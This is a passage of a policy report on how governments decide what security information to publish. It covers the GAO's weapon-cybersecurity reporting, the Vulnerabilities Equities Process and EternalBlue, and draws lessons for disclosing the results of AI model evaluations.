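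Inspectors general also depend on the people they inspect. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so a president cannot easily dismiss its head, though intelligence agencies have long resisted its reviews. Its 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapons is a good example for reporting on AI. The GAO reported that testers found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems they tested between 2012 and 2017, and that one team took full control of a system in only a day. It did not name the systems, so readers learned how bad the problem was without enemies learning where to attack. CAISI could report in the same way how many new American models failed a given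 kind of test.

Some information needs to stay secret only for a while. Anthropic could publish much of what it cut from METR's study in a year or two, when the details would no longer speed up anyone's work. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full versions of covered documents for five years, but not to publish them.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the closest government precedent for deciding case by case what to reveal. When an agency such as the NSA discovers an unknown flaw in software, the government can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret to spy on foreign targets. Under the process, the agency submits the flaw to a board of several departments, including some that defend computers. The board considers how widely used the software is, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, and how valuable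 the flaw is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

The process itself was secret at first. EFF sued under FOIA and obtained a redacted version of the rules, and in 2017 the White House published a new charter that named the participating agencies and listed the criteria. Publication caused no known harm to intelligence work. The government published its rules for handling the flaws, which are among its most sensitive secrets, while keeping the flaws themselves classified. Critics want it to take the same approach to the AI review framework.

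The results are harder to judge. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. Congress later required annual figures. In early 2025 Wyden's office released the first figures to become public. They showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had decided to keep in earlier years. They did not show how many flaws it kept, so the public cannot tell what share it disclosed.

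The process also has exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It did not submit the method for review, saying it had not bought the technical details. The charter still lets agencies exclude flaws from review if they are covered by agreements with outside partners. An AI review with the same exception would miss much, because most of the information comes from companies that want nondisclosure agreements.

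Keeping a software flaw secret for too long can harm the public. The NSA reportedly used an attack called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows, for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix. The public does not know whether the board ever reviewed EternalBlue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review process failed or the NSA bypassed it.
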